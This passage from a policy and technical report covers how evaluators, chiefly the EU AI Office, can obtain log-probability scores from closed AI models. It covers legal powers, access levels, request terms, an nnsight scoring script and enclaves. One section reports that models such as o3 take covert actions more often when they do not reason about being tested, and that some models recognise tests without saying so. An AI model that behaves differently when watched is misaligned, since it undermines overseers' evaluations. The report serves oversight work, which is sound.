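| Calibration of the model's own probabilities | Target-token scoring | Score for every possible answer | Only if every answer is one token and appears in the list |
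| Test questions in training data | Target-token scoring | One total per ordering | No |
| Rare output, one fixed string | Target-token scoring | One total per prompt | No |
| Rare behaviour in any wording | Black-box with heavy sampling | Responses, or the share that show the behaviour | No |
| Rare answer from a reasoning model | Target-token scoring after many sampled chains | Average probability per prompt | No |
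| Diagnosing how a jailbreak unfolds | Log-probabilities of chosen words at each generated position | One compliance-minus-refusal value per position | No, even at k = 200 |
| Grading the quality of text | Black-box, on the evidence from recent GPT models | Grade and stated confidence | Not needed |

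## The legal power to demand access, and how much to ask for

Most tests that need log-probabilities require target-token scoring, which the leading providers don't offer. An evaluator therefore has to persuade a provider to supply it or work with an authority that can order it. In the European Union that authority is the European Commission. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini) and fine providers that refuse.

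### When the Commission can evaluate a model

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model for either of two reasons. It may check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information it already has is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to health, safety, security or rights from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

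The choice of reason affects how soon an evaluator can start. In a compliance case, the Commission first requests the provider's documentation and any other information it needs, using the power described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The evaluator should therefore be ready to explain why existing test results don't answer the question. A systemic-risk investigation doesn't require this first step, but it covers only models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. A test of how often a model gives instructions for a chemical weapon would easily fit within such an investigation. A comparison of perplexity across languages would probably have to count as a compliance check, and the evaluator would need to name the obligation being checked.

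An outside institute has no right of access of its own, but the European Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission select these experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider being evaluated, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint some of the most experienced evaluators. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, notes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that it has worked with all the frontier labs on pre-release evaluations.

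According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

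The same article also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to an Article 91 request. It does not mention false numbers returned through an evaluation interface, although the Commission might treat those as a failure to give access. In a compliance case, the Commission could avoid having to argue this by also sending an Article 91 request that asks the provider to state in writing which model it ran and how it computed the scores. A false statement would then be grounds for a fine in itself.

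The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to access models, began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the implementing regulation followed on 10 August.

### Whether the power covers log-probabilities

Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The article doesn't mention log-probabilities or any other internal signal.

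The European Commission's implementing regulation is more detailed but doesn't name log-probabilities or logits either. It requires each access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit, and lets the Commission set minimum levels of performance and throughput. Access may extend to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and may include inspecting or modifying the system's state during use. It may also include every level of access the provider gives its own employees.

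Target-token scoring appears to fit within this wording, because a model computes logits as it processes a text and reading them is a way of inspecting its state. Employee access is an even firmer basis. In Anthropic-led work, Jones and colleagues scored fixed harmful sentences on Claude models, so staff at one leading provider have already had the kind of access an outside evaluator would request. And since the regulation allows the Commission to ask for the weights themselves, a provider would struggle to argue that the Commission can't ask for a few scores computed from them.

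The provider could make a better objection under the requirement that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A demand for log-probabilities would be hard to defend if the evaluation tested plain accuracy, but much easier to defend if it searched for one-in-a-million outputs.

A provider might also dispute whether it must build a tool it doesn't have. Under the regulation, technical constraints must not materially impede an appropriate evaluation. That seems to rule out a cap of 20 alternatives per token if the cap prevents the test from working, but it's less clear that a provider must write new software. The burden would be modest, because the model already computes the log-probabilities. All of this remains an interpretation until the Commission issues a decision requesting log-probabilities or a court rules on one.

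### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission will probably use its formal power on only a few models. A wider set of evaluations could come from the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute notes that providers may also show compliance in other ways, so an evaluator should first check whether the company has signed.

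Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions, one for models already proven to be comparably safe and one for companies that can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

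The Code comes closer than the Act to specifying the log-probabilities that evaluators need. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must give external evaluators adequate access, such as access to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator given the logits at every position of a supplied text could calculate the log-probabilities itself.

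But Apollo Research reads the same list as describing access for in-house evaluators. A company that wanted to give external evaluators less access could adopt that reading. An evaluator should therefore quote Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 in the request and ask the company to confirm in writing that the list applies to external evaluators.

Even then, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires only "appropriate" access. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, whether a company meets that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what providers generally accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risks. "The state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology.

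The difference between best practice and the state of the art matters because providers have been withdrawing log-probabilities from their commercial interfaces. If they all stop offering a signal, they can argue that it isn't best practice. They can't lower the state of the art this way, since its definition refers to research as well as to what companies do. But an evaluator's best argument is that its test cannot run without target-token scoring, because that is true whatever other companies provide.

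### Turning "appropriate" into access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more concrete reading. It considers access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combines them into three access levels, one for each standard in the Code's definition.

| Level | What it adds in model access | Standard in the Code | Suggested use |
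|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training, control over safety filters | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control over sampling, responses of safety filters | State of the art | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Full logits, activations and gradients | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

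Log-probabilities fall under AL2, which Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide today. But they define this access as viewing the log-probabilities of tokens the model generates, which GPT-4.1's public interface already offers to paying customers. A provider could therefore grant everything in AL2 without letting the evaluator get log-probabilities for a sentence it supplies.

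Full logits would solve the problem, but the proposal reserves them for AL3, even though its breakdown of access types lists logits as grey-box. Target-token scoring fits more naturally in AL2, since it reveals one number per token instead of a score for every entry in the vocabulary. An evaluator should describe target-token scoring explicitly in the request, because asking for "AL2" access doesn't guarantee it.

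*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but puts logits in AL2. It also puts the raw chain of thought in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. Because definitions differ, two parties could agree on a level and later find that they meant different things.

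Charnock and colleagues base their levels on public information about current practice and accept that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They are more definite about time limits. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Log-probabilities can make up for some of the lost time because an evaluator needs fewer samples for a precise estimate, but they don't shorten the work of designing a test or finding out why it failed.

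### Access outside the EU

Other laws and agreements are less useful for demanding access. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, but auditors may be able to carry these out through documents and interviews alone. Anyone hoping to rely on it, or on California's 2026 laws, should check whether the text gives auditors technical access to the model.

Apollo Research mentions California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws whose aims would suffer if evaluations became unreliable. But it suggests that governments could bring about deeper access through EU guidelines and US government procurement rules, and doesn't propose using either state law.

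Public institutes in Britain and the United States work largely through voluntary arrangements. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with leading developers. These arrangements can provide much more access than a public interface does. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details such as known weaknesses and safety classifier scores.

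Companies benefit from help finding holes in their safeguards, but they have less reason to help with a test that might show a model has memorised a benchmark or performs poorly in a minority language, and under a voluntary agreement they can decline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A voluntary agreement is still the quickest way to try out target-token scoring on a closed model, and a successful trial would make it harder for another provider to call the same request unreasonable.

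### How deep the access should go

Researchers disagree about how much access a sound evaluation requires. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the case, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs can bias the result, and they may misidentify the cause of a model's behaviour if they don't know its design. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). Casper co-wrote Charnock's paper, so it isn't fully independent support for his view.

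Cen and Alur, also writing in 2024, describe black-box access as the necessary minimum and see advantages in it because it reveals little of a company's trade secrets and lets auditors run the same test on very different models. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be enough. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about who must justify the level of access. The evaluator must justify each addition if black-box access is the default, while the company must justify withholding more if black-box access is considered inadequate from the start.

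An evaluator can justify a specific request for log-probabilities without settling the general dispute. A regulator checking whether a benchmark was in the training data needs the model's log-probabilities for the benchmark's published and shuffled orderings. The regulator doesn't need activations or gradients, and asking for them would give the provider reasonable grounds to object that the request is excessive.

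Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, make a stronger argument for deeper access. They are concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. When researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 to remove reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

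Reading the chain of thought may not reveal evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's analysis of the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore wants external evaluators to have access to activations and to any tools the company has built to suppress this awareness.

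Apollo Research and AVERI both have a professional interest in deeper access, but the o3 result is direct evidence that suspecting a test can change a model's behaviour. This effect also limits what log-probabilities can show. They come from the same computation as the model's words, so a model that behaves more safely when it suspects a test would probably also give a harmful answer a lower probability. An evaluator who finds a low probability can't assume it would be as low in ordinary use.

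Target-token scoring could still help measure the effect. If the interface accepts a supplied chain of thought, the evaluator could score the same harmful answer after two versions, one with a remark about being tested and one without. A large gap would show that the remark changes how likely the answer is, without requiring access to activations. But this method would miss awareness that the model never puts into words, and Apollo Research's case for white-box access is strongest there. Test awareness is less of a problem for contamination checks, because they compare scores for texts that would look equally like a test.

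Providers worry that outsiders could misuse deeper access or let others misuse it. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to sort the risks into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that stays open after a project ends. Even ordinary query access carries some risk, since a competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers. In one of their examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved external researchers in 2023, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Returning scores instead of weights avoids that kind of leak, and a secure enclave could reduce other risks.

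Google supported the RUSI report, which states that some of its threats are hypothetical. The report covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excludes government regulators and law enforcement. A provider therefore can't treat its risk ratings as settling whether the Commission, which works under statutory confidentiality rules, should get access. The list of threats is still useful for planning the regulator's own security, because thieves could steal its passwords too.

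Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose that the depth of access should match the scope of the audit and how much confidence the auditors claim in its conclusion. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. By this reasoning, a regulator can report a log-probability that a provider computed on its own servers, but should say how far the result depends on trusting the provider.

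### What to put in a written request

Under Article 92, the Commission's request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for giving access and the possible fines. It should set out the technical terms just as carefully. Before sending the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing. This is a good time to ask whether the provider's engineers already have a tool for scoring supplied text.

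Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely a model is to write one fixed dangerous sentence after each of 100,000 prompts. The technical part of the request might look like this:

| Item | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version on public sale on a stated date, unchanged throughout the test, with its identifier in every response |
| Safeguards | One run with the public system prompt and filters, and one with the fewest safeguards available; reasoning off in both |
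| Return format | Total natural-log probability of the supplied sentence at temperature 1, and its token count, for each prompt |
| Query volume | 600,000 requests in total, at no fewer than 100 a minute |
| Duration | 20 business days from the first successful test call, after which access ends automatically |
| Confidentiality | No record of prompts or scores on the provider's side; the regulator keeps individual scores secret and may publish overall results |

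Naming the model version prevents a dispute over which one the regulator tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during a 20-day pre-release evaluation, so the version tested may differ from the one released. If the provider must replace the tested version, the evaluator should repeat at least part of the test on the new one.

Testing with the filters on shows what users are likely to encounter, while testing with the fewest safeguards shows what the model might do if someone got around its safeguards. The Code's definition of a model supports asking for both, because it includes widely used versions as well as those with limited or no safeguards. A filter could block a prompt before it reaches the model, leaving no score, so the provider should return the filter's decision separately and score the sentence anyway.

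The request should cover only the data the test requires. Here, a total log-probability and a token count for each prompt are enough. The request should also specify whether a hidden system prompt comes before the evaluator's text.

The test runs 100,000 prompts under two safeguard settings and repeats each run three times to measure random variation, for a total of 600,000 requests. At 100 requests a minute, this takes a little over four days. At 10 a minute, it takes almost 42 days, longer than the four weeks that 20 business days normally cover. So a provider could grant everything else in the request and still make the test impossible to finish in time with an ordinary rate limit. For this reason, the European Commission's implementing regulation allows an access decision to set a minimum throughput.

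The access period should start when the interface works, so that setup delays don't use up testing time. The evaluator should also allow time for a second run, and remember that the provider may ask for more time to meet the Commission's deadline. Automatic expiry of access protects the provider against the forgotten accounts that Hurel and colleagues warn about.

Confidentiality is harder because measures that protect one side can expose the other. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did, which helps a provider detect theft. But a full record would also give the provider the test questions. The Commission may require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A workable compromise would be to log the account, time and amount of data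 returned, but not the text or the scores. The request would also forbid the provider to keep the prompts, although in an ordinary interface its servers would still have to read them.

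## Sending the evaluation to the model with nnsight

A provider that agrees to supply log-probabilities can write its own scoring tool or run a program that the evaluator sends. The second approach is called deferred remote execution. Researchers already use it with open-weight models. They write programs with the Python library nnsight and send them to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs them. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service in partnership with the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF.

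Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built nnsight to solve a problem of cost rather than secrecy. Their paper *NNsight and NDIF*, for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, notes that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs). Few academic groups can afford that. Its survey of papers on model internals from February 2023 onwards found that 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even after much stronger open models had come out.

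NDIF therefore loads each large model once and lets many researchers share it. This works well for models whose weights anyone may download, but several parts of the design depend on the weights being public.

### What happens to the code

When a researcher opens a model by name, nnsight downloads the model's configuration and builds a "meta" version, which has every layer with the right name and dimensions but no weights. A laptop can therefore hold the meta version of a model that is far too large for it to run, and the researcher can write code that refers to any part of the model.

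The researcher puts that code in a tracing block, a set of lines indented under the command "with model.trace(...)". Code inside the block can use values such as the sixteenth layer's output or the final logits as if the model had already computed them. The model has not run yet, but the library can catch some mistakes by passing fake data of the right dimensions through the code.

In the 2025 design, nnsight then converts the block into an intervention graph. A neural network is itself a graph, in which values feed into operations and operations produce new values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write it as C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the arrows between them. The researcher's code forms a second, usually much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two kinds of arrow connect the graphs:

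- Getters carry a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations (they are a subset of V × A′).
- Setters carry a value from the researcher's code back into one of the model's operations (a subset of V′ × A).

One of the paper's examples gives Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and uses a setter to force three neurons in one layer to a value of 10. This inverts the meaning of the output, for example from "truth" to "lie". Scoring a text needs only getters, because the evaluator reads the logits without changing the computation. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so code can't use a late layer's output to change an earlier layer in the same pass.

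The library writes the graph out as text in JSON, a common data format, and sends it to NDIF. A regulator could keep the JSON text as an exact record of the calculation behind a published score.

NDIF passes the request to the machines that already hold the model. A very large model is split across several GPUs, and each GPU receives the whole graph but holds only part of the weights. When the researcher's code needs a value that is split across GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces, runs the code on the complete value and splits it again.

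During the run, the system deletes each intermediate value as soon as no later step needs it, unless the code calls save() on that value. When the run ends, NDIF puts the saved values in a store and notifies the researcher's computer, which then downloads them.

### A script that scores four answers

The illustrative script below uses the earlier example of the camper who fills a sweater because she forgot her pillow. Its commands come from NDIF's package page for *nnsight* 0.8.4, released in November 2026.

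```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

model_name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"
ndif_key = "the evaluator's own key"

CONFIG.set_default_api_key(ndif_key)
model = TransformersModel(model_name)

prompt = "Marissa forgot her pillow, so she filled an old sweater with"
options = [" clothes", " towels", " leaves", " water"]
start = len(model.tokenizer(prompt)["input_ids"])
scores = {}

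for option in options:
    text = prompt + option
    targets = model.tokenizer(text)["input_ids"][start:]
    rows = list(range(len(targets)))

    with model.trace(text, remote=True):
        logits = model.output.logits[0, start - 1:-1].float()
        logprobs = logits.log_softmax(dim=-1)
        total = logprobs[rows, targets].sum().save()

    scores[option] = total.item()

print(scores)
```

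The first half runs on the evaluator's computer. It splits the prompt into tokens and counts them, then works out which tokens belong to each answer. The three lines under "with model.trace" run on NDIF's server.

The first of those lines selects the logits that predict the answer. The logits at each position predict the next token, so the script begins at "start - 1", the last position of the prompt, to include the prediction for the answer's first token. It leaves out the final position, which predicts the token after the answer. The call to float() converts the logits to 32-bit precision because servers often run models at 16 bits, and rounding errors could otherwise add up.

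The next line applies the log-softmax to turn the logits into log-probabilities. The last line picks out the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, adds them up and marks the sum with save(). If the model produced the invented logits from the pillow table, the four results would match the table's last column.

Before relying on such a script, the evaluator should run it locally on a small model like GPT-2. This requires changing the model's name, adding "dispatch=True" to load the weights and removing "remote=True". The scores should match those from an independent program. If adding an answer changes how the tokenizer splits the prompt, the script will score the wrong tokens, so the evaluator should check for this too. Starting each answer with a space usually prevents it.

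As written, the script sends four requests. The page for the earlier version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* shows how to run several texts through the model in one batch, with a separate block of code for each, or group several passes into a session. A remote session is sent as one request. Batching texts of different lengths requires padding, which can shift the positions, so the evaluator should compare a few batched scores with scores computed one text at a time.

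### How much data comes back

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the full set of logits for a single position takes up about 513 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. The script's four sums take up 16 bytes, plus a small packaging overhead.

The gap matters more in a large test. Suppose a regulator scores one harmful sentence of 12 tokens after each of 100,000 prompts. Returning the full logits for every token would mean sending 1.2 million sets of logits, or about 616 gigabytes, while returning one total per prompt would mean sending 0.4 megabytes. The larger transfer is still manageable, since it would take under three hours at 60 megabytes a second. But a provider has good reason to refuse it, because full logits can reveal details of the model's design that a few sums would not.

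The evaluator chooses what to save, however. They could change the script to save `model.output.logits` and receive the full logits, or add a similar line to receive the activations of any layer. So save() limits the data returned only if the evaluator is honest, and a closed provider would have to enforce its own limit on what leaves the server.

The host can still see the test under remote execution, because NDIF's server receives the prompts and answer options in readable form. Keeping them secret requires a further measure, such as a secure enclave.

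### Speed compared with local computing and Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same models on a dedicated machine with four H100 GPUs. They timed activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another to see what it affects, on a batch of 32 short sentences. All times are in seconds.

| Model | Set-up, local | Set-up, NDIF | One batch, local | One batch, NDIF |
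|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The nnsight paper reports that remote execution is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and above when a single experiment includes loading the model. Once the model was in memory, NDIF was slower than local execution at every size measured, because each request has to travel over the network. A researcher with the right hardware would finish sooner by working locally if the experiment ran more than about 27 batches on OPT-66B, or about 114 on Llama-3.1-70B.

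An outside evaluator can't run a closed model locally, so a remote service must be able to handle a large test in time. The 600,000 scorings in the previous section's sample request would take roughly 14 hours in batches of 32 at the NDIF speed for OPT-66B. A frontier model might be much slower and longer prompts would add to the time, but this is far below the 20 business days in the request. Sending the scorings one by one would be a mistake, because the network delays alone, at half a second each, would add up to three and a half days.

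These estimates assume an empty queue. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B at once, the typical response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, because the server handled one request after another. The team planned to let several users share a single pass through the model. A regulator with a deadline should ask for an instance of the model that nobody else is using.

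In a comparison with Petals, an open-source system that spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers, NDIF took about the same time for text processing alone but was much faster for activation patching. Petals runs a researcher's custom calculations on the researcher's own machine, so the model's intermediate values must travel there and back in the middle of a pass. NDIF ran the calculation on the server and returned only the final measure, such as the difference between two logits.

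The comparison shows the benefit of calculating on the server, which also applies to scoring an answer. Both systems were private copies, each on a server with one GPU, so the results may not hold for a busy public service. Petals would be a poor choice for a closed model whatever its speed, because it places parts of the model on other people's computers.

### NDIF serves open-weight models

NDIF's *Get Started* describes a free service for researchers that hosts large open-weight models, including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B, whose weights OpenAI published, and offers to load other open models on demand. A regulator could therefore use NDIF to rehearse a log-probability test on a model from OpenAI, a leading closed provider, but not to test the closed models that providers sell, such as GPT-6 Astra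 or Claude.

Regulators outside the United States should check that they can access NDIF. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for a separate library called lmprobe, says that NDIF restricts access to users based in the US. NDIF describes its models as open for public use, so the restriction may be out of date or may apply only to some models.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a key limitation of their approach is that it "does not provide access to closed-parameter, proprietary models like GPT-4 ...". But they designed the system with companies' need for secrecy in mind, and consider it "technically feasible for companies to support under these requirements". They encourage commercial providers to adopt it.

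Their claim of feasibility rests on the design, since they report no trial with a closed provider. Some support comes from Garçon, a system Anthropic built to let its researchers inspect and modify large models running on a remote cluster. Garçon dates from 2021 at the latest, so at least one closed provider has had working remote access to model internals for years. Its users were employees, though, and a company trusts employees more than outsiders. Garçon is still a useful precedent for an EU regulator, because the Commission can ask for employee-level access.

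David Bau, a co-author of the paper, expected regulators to use this kind of system eventually. His memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, July 2024) presents remote access as a middle way between closed models, which outsiders can't examine, and open ones, which nobody can recall after release. He describes the publicly funded service as a pilot that could become a template for "commercial or regulatory deployments in the future", and expects the same technical standards to form the basis for safety audits.

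Bau imagines a network of hosts rather than a single service. Some would offer technical protection against theft of closed weights, and others would be neutral third parties with no stake in the models or the products built on them. One of his reasons is that companies adapting a model don't want to show their data to its developer, who may also be a competitor. Evaluators have a similar worry about showing the developer their secret test questions.

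A neutral host would keep the questions away from the provider, but the provider would have to give the host its weights. The risk of a leak would shift from the questions to the weights, and the provider may find a new host harder to trust than a regulator that only sends queries. If the provider hosts the model itself, it keeps its weights to itself but can see the evaluator's questions. Bau's memo doesn't settle which arrangement a regulator should prefer. A neutral host seems more realistic for a few high-stakes tests than for routine ones, because the provider would have to transfer weights again for each new model version.

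Bau recommends that a shared service be able to update models automatically when someone discovers a new risk. An update during an evaluation would cause trouble because the evaluator needs the same version throughout, so the host would have to suspend updates or at least report them.

### What a closed deployment would have to change

The meta version of the model is an obvious obstacle because, although it contains no weights, it shows the number of layers, their dimensions and how they fit together. This information is public for Llama, but closed providers often keep it secret. With the meta version, users could directly read some of the details that researchers have had to extract from log-probabilities.

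A provider could instead publish a stand-in that exposes only what the test needs. The script above uses only the model's tokenizer and final logits. Such a stand-in looks feasible because nnsight can wrap any model written in the PyTorch framework, but the provider would have to write it and connect it to the real model on the server. If the tokenizer is also secret, the server could split the text into tokens and return the token count with the score. An evaluator who wants activations also needs access to the model's layers, which the provider could label by relative depth instead of by their real names.

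Authorisation would also need to change. NDIF relies on Hugging Face, the website from which nnsight downloads the meta version, to decide who may use a model. The model's owner can restrict downloads there, and anyone who can't download the meta version can't send a request. A provider with nothing on Hugging Face would need to issue its own accounts, which it could set to expire when the test ends.

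A closed model's weights need stronger protection than NDIF provides. According to the paper, users can't access the shared model's parameters directly and work with a copy instead, which prevents one researcher from damaging the model for everyone else. But a copy of secret weights is as useful to a thief as the original. The project page of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues lists access to model parameters among nnsight's key features. That access is harmless when the weights are public, but the host of a closed model would have to block any code that reads the parameters, including code that reads them indirectly, for example by feeding a layer chosen inputs and saving its outputs.

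Confining the evaluator's code may be the hardest problem, and nnsight has changed since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued for its safety. They contrast it with Garçon, which runs arbitrary code. They consider it unsafe for Garçon's users to share a model, so each user needs a separate copy. An intervention graph is more restricted because it lists known operations and their connections, and a server can inspect the list before running anything.

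Later versions of nnsight work differently. NDIF explains that version 0.6.2 captures the researcher's code and runs it directly in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't produced yet. According to the page for version 0.8.4, users can write "ordinary Python" inside the tracing block. This makes nnsight easier to use, but the paper's argument that the graph makes sharing safe no longer applies to the current software.

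NDIF may filter the code it receives, isolate it or do both, and anyone planning a deployment should check the official documentation for the safeguards in their version. A provider with secret weights would probably want more protection than a public research service. It could run the code in a separate process with no internet or disk access, permit only a short list of operations and give each evaluator a separate instance of the model. It could also approve the script before the test and then accept only new prompts. A scoring script reveals nothing about the questions, so the provider could review it without compromising the test.

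The software that companies use to serve their models may also be incompatible with nnsight. The library works with PyTorch, and NDIF provides adapters for Hugging Face's model library and for vLLM, a popular program for serving open models at high speed. A closed provider may use its own software or a different framework such as JAX, for which researchers have written a separate library called Penzai. It would then have to write an adapter or build a second version of the model in PyTorch. If it built a second version, it would have to show that this version gives the same log-probabilities as the one customers use.

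Even for open models, research tools and fast serving software don't fit together perfectly. *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on that reads and changes internal values in vLLM, ran at 8 to 44 times the speed of existing alternatives on a single GPU in its developers' own benchmarks on open-weight models. Its developers add that, without modification, it is less flexible than nnsight, and that a planned version of nnsight closes the gap in speed. The benchmarks suggest that a provider could add access to internals to a fast serving system with a fairly small piece of software, without adopting all of nnsight. The add-on also works with Inspect, the evaluation framework created by the UK's AI Security Institute, so some public evaluators could use it with little retraining.

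### When a scoring endpoint is enough

For most of the tests in this report, nnsight does more than the evaluator needs. These tests could use a scoring endpoint, a single interface function that would accept a text and a marker showing where the scored part begins, and return the total log-probability, the token count and the model's version. The interfaces to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 once returned similar scores without running customers' code.

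A scoring endpoint would cover multiple-choice answers, perplexity, contamination checks and the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The provider wouldn't have to reveal the model's architecture or run outside code next to its most valuable asset. It would still have to limit queries, since someone could learn about the model from many scores, but that is much easier than making remote code safe. A provider would have difficulty calling the requirement unreasonable.

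| | Scoring endpoint | Remote execution with nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends | Text to score | Text and a program |
| The provider discloses | Scores and token counts | Also the parts of the model that the program can refer to |
| Main work for the provider | One new function | Confining code, filtering results, adapting its serving software |
| A new kind of measurement | The provider must add it | The evaluator changes the script |
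| Used on closed models | Yes, commercially, on GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 | Only in-house, with Anthropic's Garçon, a similar system |

Remote execution becomes worthwhile when the evaluator needs activations. The previous section's strongest case for needing them was a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, which log-probabilities cannot reliably reveal. An evaluator could train a probe, a small program that checks a layer's activations for signs of this recognition. The probe could run beside the model and return one number per prompt.

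Another reason to choose nnsight is that it can run custom calculations on the server. Park and colleagues' measure of how a jailbreak unfolds compares about 100 chosen words at every position the model generates. A script could look them all up on the server and return one value per position. Reasoning models require averaging over many chains of thought. This could also be done on the server, so the provider wouldn't have to release the chains.

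The provider's engineers could also build either of these calculations into an endpoint. If the regulator knows exactly what to measure and will run the same test on every model, an endpoint is probably the better choice, because its code needs only one security review. Remote execution suits an investigation in which each result determines the next measurement, because an evaluator with 20 business days can't wait a week for each change to an endpoint.

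Using nnsight wouldn't make the numbers more trustworthy. The evaluators' own code would compute the log-softmax, but the provider would still supply the logits and control the machine, so it could substitute a different model without changing the script.

A sensible evaluator would therefore request a scoring endpoint first and request remote execution separately, naming the test that requires it. If the provider refuses to run outside code, the evaluator can still collect the scores that need only the endpoint.

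## Keeping the test and the model secret from each other

A scoring endpoint or an nnsight server would give the evaluator log-probabilities, but it would also expose every prompt to the provider. A secure enclave can hide the prompts from the provider and the weights from the evaluator during the same test. In 2026, Google DeepMind and outside evaluators used one to test a proprietary Gemini model. They collected text rather than log-probabilities, and the evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways.

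### Why both sides need secrecy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict in terms of sets. P(M) and P(E) are the things that the model owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and R(M) and R(E) are the things that each needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

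P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

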